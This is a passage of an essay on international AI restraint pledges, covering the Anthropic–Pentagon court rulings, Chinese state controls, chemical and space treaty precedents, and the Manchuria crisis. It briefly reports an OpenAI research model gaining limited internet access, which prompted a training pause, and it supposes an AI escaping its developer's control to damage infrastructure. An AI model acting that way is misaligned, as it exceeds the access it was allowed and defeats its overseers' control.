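In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The statute defined a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Once the military had deployed a model, the company could not open, alter or shut it down, or see what the military asked it. Its limits on use were written into contracts, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The statute did not allow Hegseth to make contractors boycott the company. The Justice Department had already retreated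 from the boycott before the ruling, telling the court that contractors could go on using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Lin accepted all along that the Pentagon was free to choose its own suppliers.

The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it had refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority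 found that the limits built into Claude and the unresolved contract dispute gave the Pentagon sufficient grounds to doubt whether it could rely on the model in military operations, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

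The facts in the two courts' rulings are compatible, though the courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can influence its models. The company cannot change a model once it is deployed, but it decides how the model behaves before delivering it. Because a deployed Claude model cannot be changed piecemeal, Anthropic has the same opportunity with each replacement. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeal, argued that a supplier able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. An army has good reason to worry about that. But a supplier that might refuse would also reassure a rival that the technology will be used with restraint, and under this ruling the Pentagon may exclude a firm because it might refuse.

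Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, did not think the statute covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), also criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's discussions pointed to other kinds of threat. On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. It argued that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November.

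### How much a refusal is worth

The American developer of Claude refused its government on a military question and did not back down when threatened with the loss of much of its business. This is evidence that a private firm can veto some government uses of its AI, and a promise to restrain those uses might depend on such a veto. The government punished the firm but never ordered it to supply Claude without limits.

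A rival should be careful about what it infers from that. Hegseth may have left the Defense Production Act unused because the lawyers doubted it would work, or because he didn't need it. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it at about the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. If Hegseth simply didn't need an order, the government might still issue one when only one firm can supply what it needs. That is also when the firm's refusal would protect the rival most.

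Anthropic's refusal also did not cover AI-assisted attacks on Chinese computer networks. One of its two limits protects Americans from their own government, and the other concerns weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon's usage policy expressly permitted offensive cyber operations. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and adds that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. Anthropic was thus helping with work that Beijing had more reason to fear than the uses the company had refused the Pentagon.

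Punishing one firm also affects other firms. In the earlier example of a government and an irreplaceable firm, suppose that watching Anthropic's treatment lowered the firm's chance of refusing from 0.8 to 0.5. The promise of use restraint would then hold with probability 0.90 instead of 0.96. The loss is modest, but it would matter to a rival that needed 0.95.

The punishment was only partial, however. By April 2026, senior White House officials were discussing collaboration on Mythos with Amodei, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy the model. A firm whose model the government badly wants can evidently refuse some requests and keep a working relationship, which should make the next firm with an equally good model a little less afraid to refuse.

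### Restraint that no government ordered

Developers sometimes hold back voluntarily. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. OpenAI went further and twice paused some of its training. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second pause and a central system that can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

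These pauses show that a leading laboratory can stop quickly when its managers want to, so if a government could order a stop, the laboratory would already have the means to carry it out. They are weaker evidence that firms would stay paused for long. The second pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI decided both when to stop and when to resume. Nobody knows whether it would have paused for a year while its competitors kept training.

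The companies' own policies suggest that it might not, because they contain the escape clauses that Brundage pointed out. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little to the danger.

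That reasoning has some merit, since a firm that abstains alone may lose its influence and prevent very little harm. But neither clause was limited to American competitors, so a release in Hangzhou could lead a laboratory in San Francisco to loosen its safeguards. If Washington based a pledge on its firms' voluntary policies, the pledge would depend partly on Chinese companies, over which Washington has no authority. An agreement that bound both countries' firms in practice would remove the condition that triggers the clauses.

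### What Beijing can require

Chinese law gives the state a much broader claim on companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has ordered mobilization. A Chinese developer that objected to either demand would have little chance of stopping it in court, so it could not easily do what Anthropic did.

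The Communist Party also has members inside the firms. Its constitution calls for a Party organization wherever three or more members work, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for that organization's activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the organization helps decide major questions. In a private firm, the Party constitution gives it a narrower role, which includes guiding the firm and seeing that it obeys the law. This role gives the Party information and influence, but does not put it in charge of the laboratory.

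Beijing's licensing rules are more specific to AI. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. This gives Beijing a mandatory check before release, whereas Washington has a voluntary review. The measures do not apply to systems that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, such as those for its own use or for export.

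Chinese officials can also restrict the movement of people and technology. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. In August 2020 Beijing added content-recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok by its Chinese owner, ByteDance. Like the American letter to Anthropic, these measures keep technology in the country but do not let the state decide what a firm builds.

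The Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering". Beijing can also allocate computing power, direct state purchasing and press private firms into partnerships with state-owned ones, so it has less need than Washington to take over a company. If a laboratory resisted on a military or security matter, the essay predicts that Beijing would first tighten licensing and issue direct instructions, and would formally seize the laboratory only if those steps failed.

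### Why those powers are incomplete

Chinese companies have nevertheless acted without the government's approval. The ride-hailing firm Didi sold shares in New York in June 2021, although China's internet regulator had reportedly suggested that it wait. Within days the regulator opened a security review and had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores, and a year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion). As in the Anthropic dispute, the government punished the firm after failing to persuade it. The punishment was heavier and no court intervened, so it was probably a stronger warning to other Chinese firms. But a single breach can be enough to defeat a pledge to restrain AI development, because even a severe penalty does not undo a training run that has already happened.

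The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, in *High Wire* (2024), describes Chinese technology regulation as swinging between laxity and sudden crackdowns, partly because lower-level officials wait for signals from the top leadership. An explicit promise by Xi to another president would be a very strong signal, so compliance might be better than usual, at least while the leadership was paying attention.

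China's local governments have aims of their own. *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy projects by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, found that ministries and provinces had to bargain with one another over decisions that outsiders took to be simple commands. China is more centralized now, but Xi still complained in July 2025 that provinces kept proposing the same projects in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked whether every province should be developing those industries. A city that has paid for a data centre and backed a local laboratory has a reason to overlook a breach of Beijing's rules.

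China's mid-2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is a useful test, because it too required officials to shut down computers across the country. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero that summer and was back at about a fifth by January 2022. The estimate relies on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so some miners may have hidden their locations for a time instead of shutting down. Either way, a great deal of mining survived the ban. Training a frontier model would be harder to conceal because it needs so many chips at once, and far fewer companies could attempt it. The case suggests that Beijing could not count on stopping small operators, but it is weaker evidence about the leading laboratories.

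China's AI laboratories are mostly private, and the state cannot ensure their success by giving them orders. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, to train its next model on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. The attempt failed for technical reasons, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. According to the *Cairo Review*, Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but a laboratory that loses its best engineers or answers mainly to officials may fall behind even with privileged access to computers.

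That dilemma limits Beijing's ability to build an advantage more than its ability to give one up, because Beijing would not need the engineers' enthusiasm to make a laboratory stop. It would still need to find out about the training in time.

There is little sign that Chinese firms could veto the state's uses of their AI. An essay in the Cairo Review reports that Chinese writing on military AI gives the state final authority and leaves no room for a private laboratory's moral objections. The essay finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military industry, though an American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was assisting China's military. If the essay is right, the laboratories' distance from the military offers Washington some comfort, but that distance reflects what the state has asked of them so far and would disappear if the state asked for more.

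### "Soft" nationalization

Writers on AI policy often call the American trend *soft nationalization*, in which the government gradually gains control of companies that stay privately owned. The Cairo Review divides the process into stages. Officials first obtain information through reports and tests. They then gain a say over access to training runs, some releases and the publication of weights. The next stage is classified development and a government claim on the firm's computing capacity. Outright ownership would follow only if all this failed, or after a crisis such as a military confrontation or a Chinese breakthrough. Trump has shown interest in public ownership of shares in the leading laboratories, and the government has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

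The phrase captures the important point that a government can direct a company without owning it. The stages fit the events of 2026 less well. Washington blocked the distribution of Fable 5 and reportedly had a developer's engineers working inside an intelligence agency while its reviews of new models were still voluntary. Its control over the release and military use of models has grown faster than its basic knowledge of what the laboratories are training.

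That order of events creates a problem for a government that wants to make a pledge. Access to the newest models makes the government better able to use them against a rival, and its pressure on suppliers weakens the private veto, so a promise of use restraint becomes harder to believe. A promise of development restraint gains little credibility until officials can detect a training run before it finishes and order the company to stop. In the United States, that would almost certainly require a new statute. Beijing could probably issue such an order already, but it would still have to learn of the run from a company or city government that might prefer not to report it.

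## How earlier treaties bound private companies

The promises that the United States and China made in 2026 do not mention companies. When a promise leaves companies out, the default rule in international law is lenient towards the government that made the promise.

### What a state answers for

The standard statement of the rule is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The UN General Assembly took note of its articles that December but has never turned them into a treaty. Courts still rely on many of them as customary law.

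A state is responsible for what its organs, such as ministries, courts, provinces and regiments, do in their official capacity. This holds even if they exceed their orders or the constitution gives the central government no power to overrule them. But a private company's act counts as the state's own mainly if the law gave the company public powers (to guard prisoners, for example), if the state instructed or controlled the conduct, or if the state later adopted it.

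A government's control over a private group is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for financing and supplying the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, but not for the rebels' abuses in general, because their dependence on American help did not prove that the United States controlled the operations in question. By that standard, a laboratory with large Pentagon contracts is still a private actor. If it trained a model that the United States had promised not to train, without being told to by any official, the training would not in itself be an act of the United States.

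States have a separate duty to prevent harm by private parties. A government is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect a foreign embassy from a mob or to recover it afterward, though it is not responsible for the mob's actions. A similar duty applies to pollution. In a case that ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. The usual standard is due diligence, so a state that regulates with reasonable care has not breached its duty even if harm occurs.

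The Commission also drafted articles on preventing harm across borders. They cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, which could describe advanced AI, but only if the harm follows from the activity's physical consequences without a policy decision in between. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the state must guard against an accidental explosion, but the articles do not cover a decision to fire the weapons. An AI system that escaped its developer's control and wrecked a neighbour's power stations might qualify, though lawyers would argue about whether damage done through software is physical. The articles do not cover a rival's fear that the leading state will one day choose to exploit its lead.

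States can agree to a stricter duty, so the wording of a pledge matters. A pledge that "the United States will not train such a model" does not cover private firms. If the government promises to take all reasonable steps to stop anyone from training the model, carelessness becomes a breach. A promise to *ensure* that nobody under its jurisdiction trains the model would normally require no more than that, because courts usually read a duty to ensure as one of due diligence, as the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea did in 2011. To make any such training a breach, however hard officials tried to prevent it, the government would have to guarantee the result, for instance by agreeing to answer for private training as if it were its own.

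The strictest treaty wording removes involuntary defection as a legal excuse, but it gives the government no new power over its firms, so a rival that already doubted the government's ability to control them has little reason to change its mind. Lamberth and Scharre found in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the legal status of past arms agreements seemed to make little difference to their success. States complied mostly because they feared that others would respond in kind. Stricter wording supports this deterrent a little by making clear when a breach has happened. The injured state may then lawfully suspend obligations of its own, in proportion to the breach and without using force.

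### Responsibility for private satellites

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their "national activities" in space, even when private bodies carry them out, and requires states to authorize and continuously supervise those private activities. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted room for companies.

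Supervision can still fail. In December 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to license four satellites from Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because it feared that satellites so small would be hard to track. Swarm launched them the next month anyway, on an Indian rocket. The commission later fined Swarm $900,000, but the satellites were already in orbit and the United States was responsible for them.

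Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, exposed another weakness. Ukraine's army came to depend on it soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025), Musk told a senior engineer in about late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed, though Ukraine later recaptured the town. Three people familiar with the order thought Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error.

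A widely known story about Crimea comes from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, which described him ordering Starlink to disable coverage there to stop an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had turned down a request to extend it, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. If Reuters is right about Kherson, Musk withdrew existing service from troops there in the middle of an offensive, rather than declining to extend it as he did in Crimea. Named witnesses near the front described the Kherson outage, although one remembered it lasting hours and another days. The evidence that Musk ordered it comes from anonymous sources.

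Neither decision seems to have put the United States in breach of the Outer Space Treaty. The treaty holds a government responsible for its companies' activities in space, but it has no rule about which army a satellite company must serve or when it may stop. Holding a state responsible for a firm achieves very little when no rule covers what the firm did. The American government, as the company's supervisor, was also poorly informed. The shutdown surprised American military and foreign-policy officials, and when Ukrainians called the Pentagon in panic, they received few explanations.

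Russia largely disregarded the legal distinction between a company and its government. That September it warned at the United Nations that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation".

Kherson is relevant to a pledge of use restraint because a private company's veto worked there. It took effect at once because SpaceX ran the network itself, whereas Anthropic could not switch off a Claude model that the Pentagon had already deployed. But the veto also showed that a company can harm its government's partners, since it protected Russian forces from the Ukrainian army, which the United States was helping.

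Washington has since gained more control. The Pentagon agreed in mid-2023 to pay for Starlink coverage in Ukraine, and Ukrainian forces now also use Starshield, a military version that Musk says the US government owns and controls. On 14 October 2026, during a quarrel between Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian command reported that drones were losing their Starshield connection above 160 kilometres per hour, and several operations failed. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) describes a tighter limit of 60 to 80 kilometres per hour the next day, which then eased. But a Ukrainian defence ministry source said that day that the service was working again in motion, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*.

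It is also unclear who gave the order. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that it came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). One senior official added that it did not come from the president. Axios's sources denied that the administration was involved at all, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). If Reuters is right, the government did to a partner in 2026 roughly what a businessman had done in 2022. The legal position would be different, however, because an official order from the White House is an act of the United States even if the president never heard of it.

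### The Chemical Weapons Convention

A treaty can bind companies more tightly by specifying what governments must make them do. The most developed example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 members. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients also have ordinary uses, so the treaty had to cover private industry. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be made into mustard gas but is also used in inks and dyes.

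Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass criminal laws that apply the ban to everyone on its territory and to its citizens abroad. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities report to their own government, which sends declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its inspectors then visit plants to check the declarations. They give 48 hours' notice at plants with the riskier industrial chemicals and 120 hours at most others. A member that suspects cheating can also demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory, declared or not.

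In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspected industrial sites 241 times. About 5,000 sites were open to inspection, which works out to an average of roughly one visit per site every twenty years, though inspectors visited sites with the most dangerous chemicals much more often. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The system therefore relies heavily on national governments to police their own companies, and foreign inspectors have a small chance of exposing a false declaration.

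The American chemical industry supported the treaty. Its main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the negotiators for years and helped to shape rules that protected trade secrets. Companies did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. They also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed outside the treaty, which restricted trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The association estimated the potential loss at $600 million a year, only about 1% of the industry's exports. Even that estimate may be high, because the association was lobbying for ratification at the time.

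Such a small incentive could be enough because the treaty required the companies to give up very little. Nerve gas had no civilian market, and some companies did not want to supply the military. In 1990 two manufacturers, Occidental Chemical and Mobay, refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for new nerve-gas shells. That June, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons, so the companies' refusal was not tested for long.

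Even with the industry's support, the United States was slow to bind its firms. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect, by 74 to 26 and with 28 conditions. But officials needed a statute before they could demand data from private companies or bring foreign inspectors into their plants, and Congress did not pass one until October 1998. The Commerce Department finished its rules at the end of 1999, and inspectors first visited commercial American plants in the spring of 2000. For three years, the United States was a full member but could not meet its commitments on its own industry, while inspectors were already visiting competitors' plants in Europe and Japan.

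Congress also wrote exceptions into the 1998 Act. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no such right. Samples may not leave the country for analysis, and some plants that handle listed chemicals only in dilute mixtures do not have to declare them. If a plant's owner objects to an inspection, officials need a search warrant. The warrant rule reflects the Constitution and probably does other countries little harm. The president's power to refuse is more serious, because a president would be most tempted to use it at the sites a rival most wanted to see.

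Governments have committed the best-known breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. International investigators found that Syria's armed forces had used sarin and chlorine, and Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. The treaty seems to have restrained the large chemical companies better than it restrained those two states, though the companies had much less reason to break it.

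### The proposal for an "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe, who proposed an AI cartel in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cite the chemical industry as one precedent but do not want to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention. They argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose military and commercial secrets. They would therefore leave AI itself unrestricted and require members to make their military AI look different from civilian AI.

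Military systems might carry a cryptographic marker, run on special chips or isolated networks, and make decisions in steps an auditor could follow. The members would audit one another's military systems. They would supply advanced military AI, or offer security guarantees, only to countries that met the standards. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports to countries that do not accept safeguards. Vaynman and Volpe think one dominant state could not impose such rules, because AI spreads too easily. They don't think the United States and China could do it alone either, because other states and private firms also shape how AI is used.

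The commercial benefits that might attract firms to an agreement all have precedents. Timber approved by the Forest Stewardship Council sells for more, and chemical companies feared losing markets if they were left out of an agreement. The Kimberley Process, a scheme in 86 countries to keep diamonds that finance wars off the market, relies on customs services for enforcement that firms could not afford alone.

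Higher prices and the fear of exclusion both depend on what buyers want. Governments are the main customers for military AI, so they could pay more for marked systems or refuse to buy any others. But in 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions, and it excluded Anthropic for keeping two of them. Commercial incentives would draw firms into a cartel only if governments first wanted one.

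The cartel would also let members build as many military AI systems as they liked, provided they marked them properly, and it would not limit the training of civilian models. It would therefore not be a pledge of restraint, but it could support a pledge to restrain the use of military AI, because a rival that can see which systems are military has a better idea of what it would face if the pledge failed.

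Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel would work only if members could not keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from cheating, and if being first to the most advanced AI would not let a state eliminate its adversaries. Those conditions rule out the large, rapid shift in power that creates the commitment problem, so under them the cartel could make an ordinary arms competition less dangerous. But the rival most needs a credible promise when the conditions don't hold, and by Vaynman and Volpe's account, members would then be too tempted to cheat.

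### Where AI differs from chemicals

Lamberth and Scharre observe that nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states have given up chemical weapons much more readily because these are less useful to them. Advanced AI looks much more like the nuclear case, and it is also valuable to companies. A ban on training beyond some limit would take away the product a leading laboratory's business depends on, so $600 million a year would not buy its support. Vaynman and Volpe's marking rules would cost a firm far less, so the chemical precedent is more relevant to their proposal than to a pledge to restrain development.

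AI also changes faster than treaties do. Lamberth and Scharre recall that an agreement before the First World War banned poison gas only when projectiles released it, so Germany technically complied when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not have that gap, because it bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. Its lists, which determine what companies must declare, are much less flexible. Members first agreed to change them in November 2019, when they added the family of nerve agents used in Salisbury twenty months earlier. An AI standard that named particular chips or training methods could become useless in that time. A small cartel might let engineers revise its standards without a new treaty, but the members would then have to trust the engineers.

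Trade secrets were a manageable problem for chemical companies because inspectors mostly needed to establish that a plant was not making listed chemicals, so the company could keep much of its process secret. Congress still prohibited sending samples abroad. With AI, the weights and training methods an inspector might need to examine are often what the developer most wants to protect.

The small number of leading AI developers makes them easier to inspect. If the 241 inspections of 2019 had covered a dozen AI companies instead of 5,000 chemical sites, each company would have received about twenty visits that year. But a government may find it hard to threaten a firm it cannot replace. SpaceX had about $22 billion in federal contracts in 2025 when Musk, in a dispute with Trump, threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but Insurance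 Journal reports that NASA's lawyers had already begun working out whether it counted as notice of ending the contract. A government does not usually risk losing a service it cannot replace when one of its chemical companies is excluded from a market.

The most damaging difference is that AI models can be copied. By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, and burned nerve agent cannot be recovered. Inspectors can also compare the chemicals that enter a plant with those that leave it. Copying a model removes nothing from the original, so this kind of check would not detect it, and the owner could move the copy elsewhere well within the 48 hours' notice that a chemical plant receives.

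The cartel's markers have the same weakness. A military could cheat by running an unmarked copy of a civilian model, which would look like any other civilian model. An auditor who found that copy in a command centre would have strong evidence of a breach, but would first need access to the centre.

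## Whether leaders can answer for their own security agencies

A government that took over its AI developers would no longer have to worry about a private firm breaking its pledge, but it would depend instead on the officers and officials who ran the systems. The state is legally responsible for what they do even when they disobey it, though this responsibility doesn't make them easier to control.

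### Why an agency may not obey

Economists speak of a *principal-agent problem* when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) who knows more about it and has somewhat different aims. The political scientist Peter Feaver applied the idea to armed forces in *Armed Servants* (2003), with civilian leaders as the principal and the military as the agent. The military "works" when it does what the leaders would want if they knew everything it knows, and otherwise it "shirks". Shirking in this sense isn't limited to laziness, and includes a general exaggerating the drawbacks of an option the president favours or a colonel starting a war the leaders don't want.

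In the simplest version, an agent disobeys when its gain exceeds the punishment multiplied by the chance of discovery. Suppose an agency values a forbidden AI system at 10 and would lose 40 if the country's leaders found out. It will obey only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above one in four. Secrecy lowers that chance. Success may also reduce the punishment, since a president who discovers a valuable new weapon may prefer to keep it and forgive the people who built it.

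Feaver thought the model fitted American history fairly well. During the Cold War, civilians watched the armed forces closely, and officers mostly obeyed because they expected to be punished otherwise. Officers shirked more in the 1990s, when they disagreed more with their leaders and feared them less. But most of this shirking was argument, delay and leaking, which would rarely break a promise to a foreign state.

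Leaders can look for disobedience themselves or wait for someone else to report it. In the winter of 1971–72, aircraft under the American general John Lavelle bombed North Vietnam in breach of the written rules, and crews reported enemy fire that had not occurred. A sergeant, Lonnie Franks, exposed the false reports by writing to a senator, and the Air Force removed Lavelle. Decades later, researchers found White House tapes on which Richard Nixon approved wider strikes in February 1972 and wanted them kept quiet. It is therefore still unclear how far Lavelle was disobeying, and North Vietnam could hardly have known at the time.

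In the earlier comparison, a single state holder had a 0.8 chance of keeping a promise not to use AI against the rival, B. Suppose that figure describes only the leaders, and that an agency with its own copy of the model could attack without them but has a 0.9 chance of refraining. The chance that the promise holds is then 0.72. A second such agency lowers it to 0.65, just below the two thirds that B needs.

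### Manchuria, 1931

Japan's Kwantung Army is the best-known case of an army making its own foreign policy. Japan kept this garrison of about 10,000 men in southern Manchuria, in north-eastern China, to guard a leased coastal territory and a Japanese-owned railway. Many of its officers wanted Japan to take the whole region. In June 1928 Colonel Daisaku Kōmoto, one of these officers, killed Zhang Zuolin, the warlord who ruled Manchuria, by having his train bombed. Japan's prime minister told the emperor that he would punish the culprits, but the army resisted and Kōmoto only lost his post. The prime minister resigned in 1929. Other officers could reasonably conclude that they would face little punishment for similar acts.

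Two staff officers, Lieutenant Colonel Kanji Ishiwara and Colonel Seishirō Itagaki, planned the next attempt. Rumours of it reached Tokyo in September 1931, and the war minister sent a general, Yoshitsugu Tatekawa, with a message to restrain them. Tatekawa sympathized with the plotters. He reached the city of Mukden on the evening of 18 September and let his hosts entertain him at a restaurant without first delivering his message. At about 10:20 that night, a lieutenant set off a small explosive charge beside the railway. It did so little damage that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The army blamed Chinese saboteurs, attacked a nearby barracks and held Mukden by the next day.

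The cabinet met on 19 September and resolved not to widen the conflict. On 21 September the Kwantung Army moved on to the city of Jilin, and the commander of Japan's army in Korea sent troops across the border to help, without the emperor's permission. The next day the cabinet agreed to pay for them.

China appealed to the League of Nations. The Japanese government declared on 24 September that it had no territorial designs on Manchuria, and on 30 September it voted for a League resolution recording its promise to withdraw its troops to the railway zone as soon as Japanese lives and property were safe. Eight days later, army aircraft bombed Jinzhou, far outside the zone. On 24 October the League's Council voted 13 to 1 to call on Japan to withdraw by 16 November, but Japan's vote against the resolution left it without binding force. The army took the northern city of Qiqihar on 19 November.

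In late November, Japan's foreign minister assured the United States that the army would not attack Jinzhou. Troops were already moving towards it, but this time the chief of staff in Tokyo used authority delegated by the emperor to order them back, and they obeyed. The cabinet fell on 11 December. Under the next cabinet, the army occupied Jinzhou on 3 January 1932. On 1 March, the army's allies proclaimed the state of Manchukuo, which Japan controlled.

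Historians disagree about how far Tokyo was unable, rather than unwilling, to stop the army. Sadako Ogata's *Defiance in Manchuria* (1964) emphasizes that officers in the field defied the army's own high command as well as the cabinet. Under the constitution, the chief of staff answered to the emperor instead of the ministers, and the army could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing the war minister. Ministers also had reason to fear for their lives. In October 1931 the authorities discovered a plot by other officers to install a military government, and its leader was confined for 20 days.

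But the cabinet could have refused to pay for the troops from Korea, and it punished nobody for the attack. Many generals in Tokyo also wanted Manchuria and objected mainly to the timing. The retreat from Jinzhou suggests that earlier instructions failed partly because nobody had insisted on them. Tokyo probably could not have prevented the explosion once it had trusted Tatekawa to stop the plot. It could perhaps have stopped the advance that autumn, at some risk of a coup, though by January it no longer wanted to.

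Foreign officials had to judge this as it happened. On 22 September the American minister to China, Nelson Johnson, told Washington that the attack was an aggressive act by Japan, apparently long planned. RealClearHistory's *Japan's Conquest of Manchuria* (2016) recounts that he found no evidence that minor, irresponsible officials were behind it. The attack had indeed been planned, but by two staff officers rather than the cabinet. Johnson's superior, Secretary of State Henry Stimson, was more inclined to believe that the Japanese government was divided. The Japanese ambassador persuaded him that foreign pressure would weaken the civilians in the cabinet, so he opposed sending a League commission of inquiry that September.

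Stimson's patience was sensible if the civilians had a chance of regaining control, but it also gave the army time. He stopped waiting after Jinzhou fell, and on 7 January 1932 he told Japan and China that the United States would not recognize changes made by force. By 9 January, according to the State Department's *List of Papers*, Britain's Foreign Office had announced that it would not send a similar note, and had only asked Tokyo to confirm an assurance of 28 December about foreign trade in Manchuria. The League eventually sent its commission, which rejected Japan's claim of self-defence, and in February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted findings against Japan by 42 votes to one. By then it mattered very little who had given the first order, since Japan had formally recognized Manchukuo.

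Manchuria is an extreme example. American commanders have no comparable right to bypass the civilian government, and Xi Jinping personally chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces. But the Kwantung Army took more than five months to occupy the region, and foreign consuls could see its soldiers. A security agency's cyberattack might be over before the country's leaders heard of it, leaving them no chance to order a halt or a withdrawal.

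### Who in Washington would know

The atomic bomb programme of the Second World War shows how few people may know about a decisive weapon. In 1943 Stimson, by then secretary of war, persuaded Senator Harry Truman to stop asking about some expensive factories. Truman still didn't know what they made when he became vice president in January 1945, and he received a full briefing only on 25 April, 13 days after he became president.

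The modern form of such secrecy is the *special access program*, a set of security rules for the Pentagon's most sensitive technologies and operations. Patell and Guest think such a program might cover weapons designed with advanced AI. Congressional committees normally receive reports on these programs. But if the defense secretary gives a program "waived" status, the Pentagon may leave information out of the reports and share it only with the chair, the senior opposition member and two designated staff on each of the defense and intelligence committees.

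Patell and Guest propose that the Pentagon stop using waived status for AI-derived programs, or that Congress forbid it for certain weapons. They also suggest that the Pentagon promise to use such weapons only in response to aggression, and that it include its under secretary for policy, who helps oversee the programs, in talks with rivals. Ending waivers would probably do the most to check a disobedient agency, because more people outside the agency could raise the alarm. It would not help if the agency kept the work out of the system altogether.

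A *covert action* is an operation to influence events abroad in which the United States means to hide its role. The president must normally notify the intelligence committees before one begins, but the law allows several exceptions:

- In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees.
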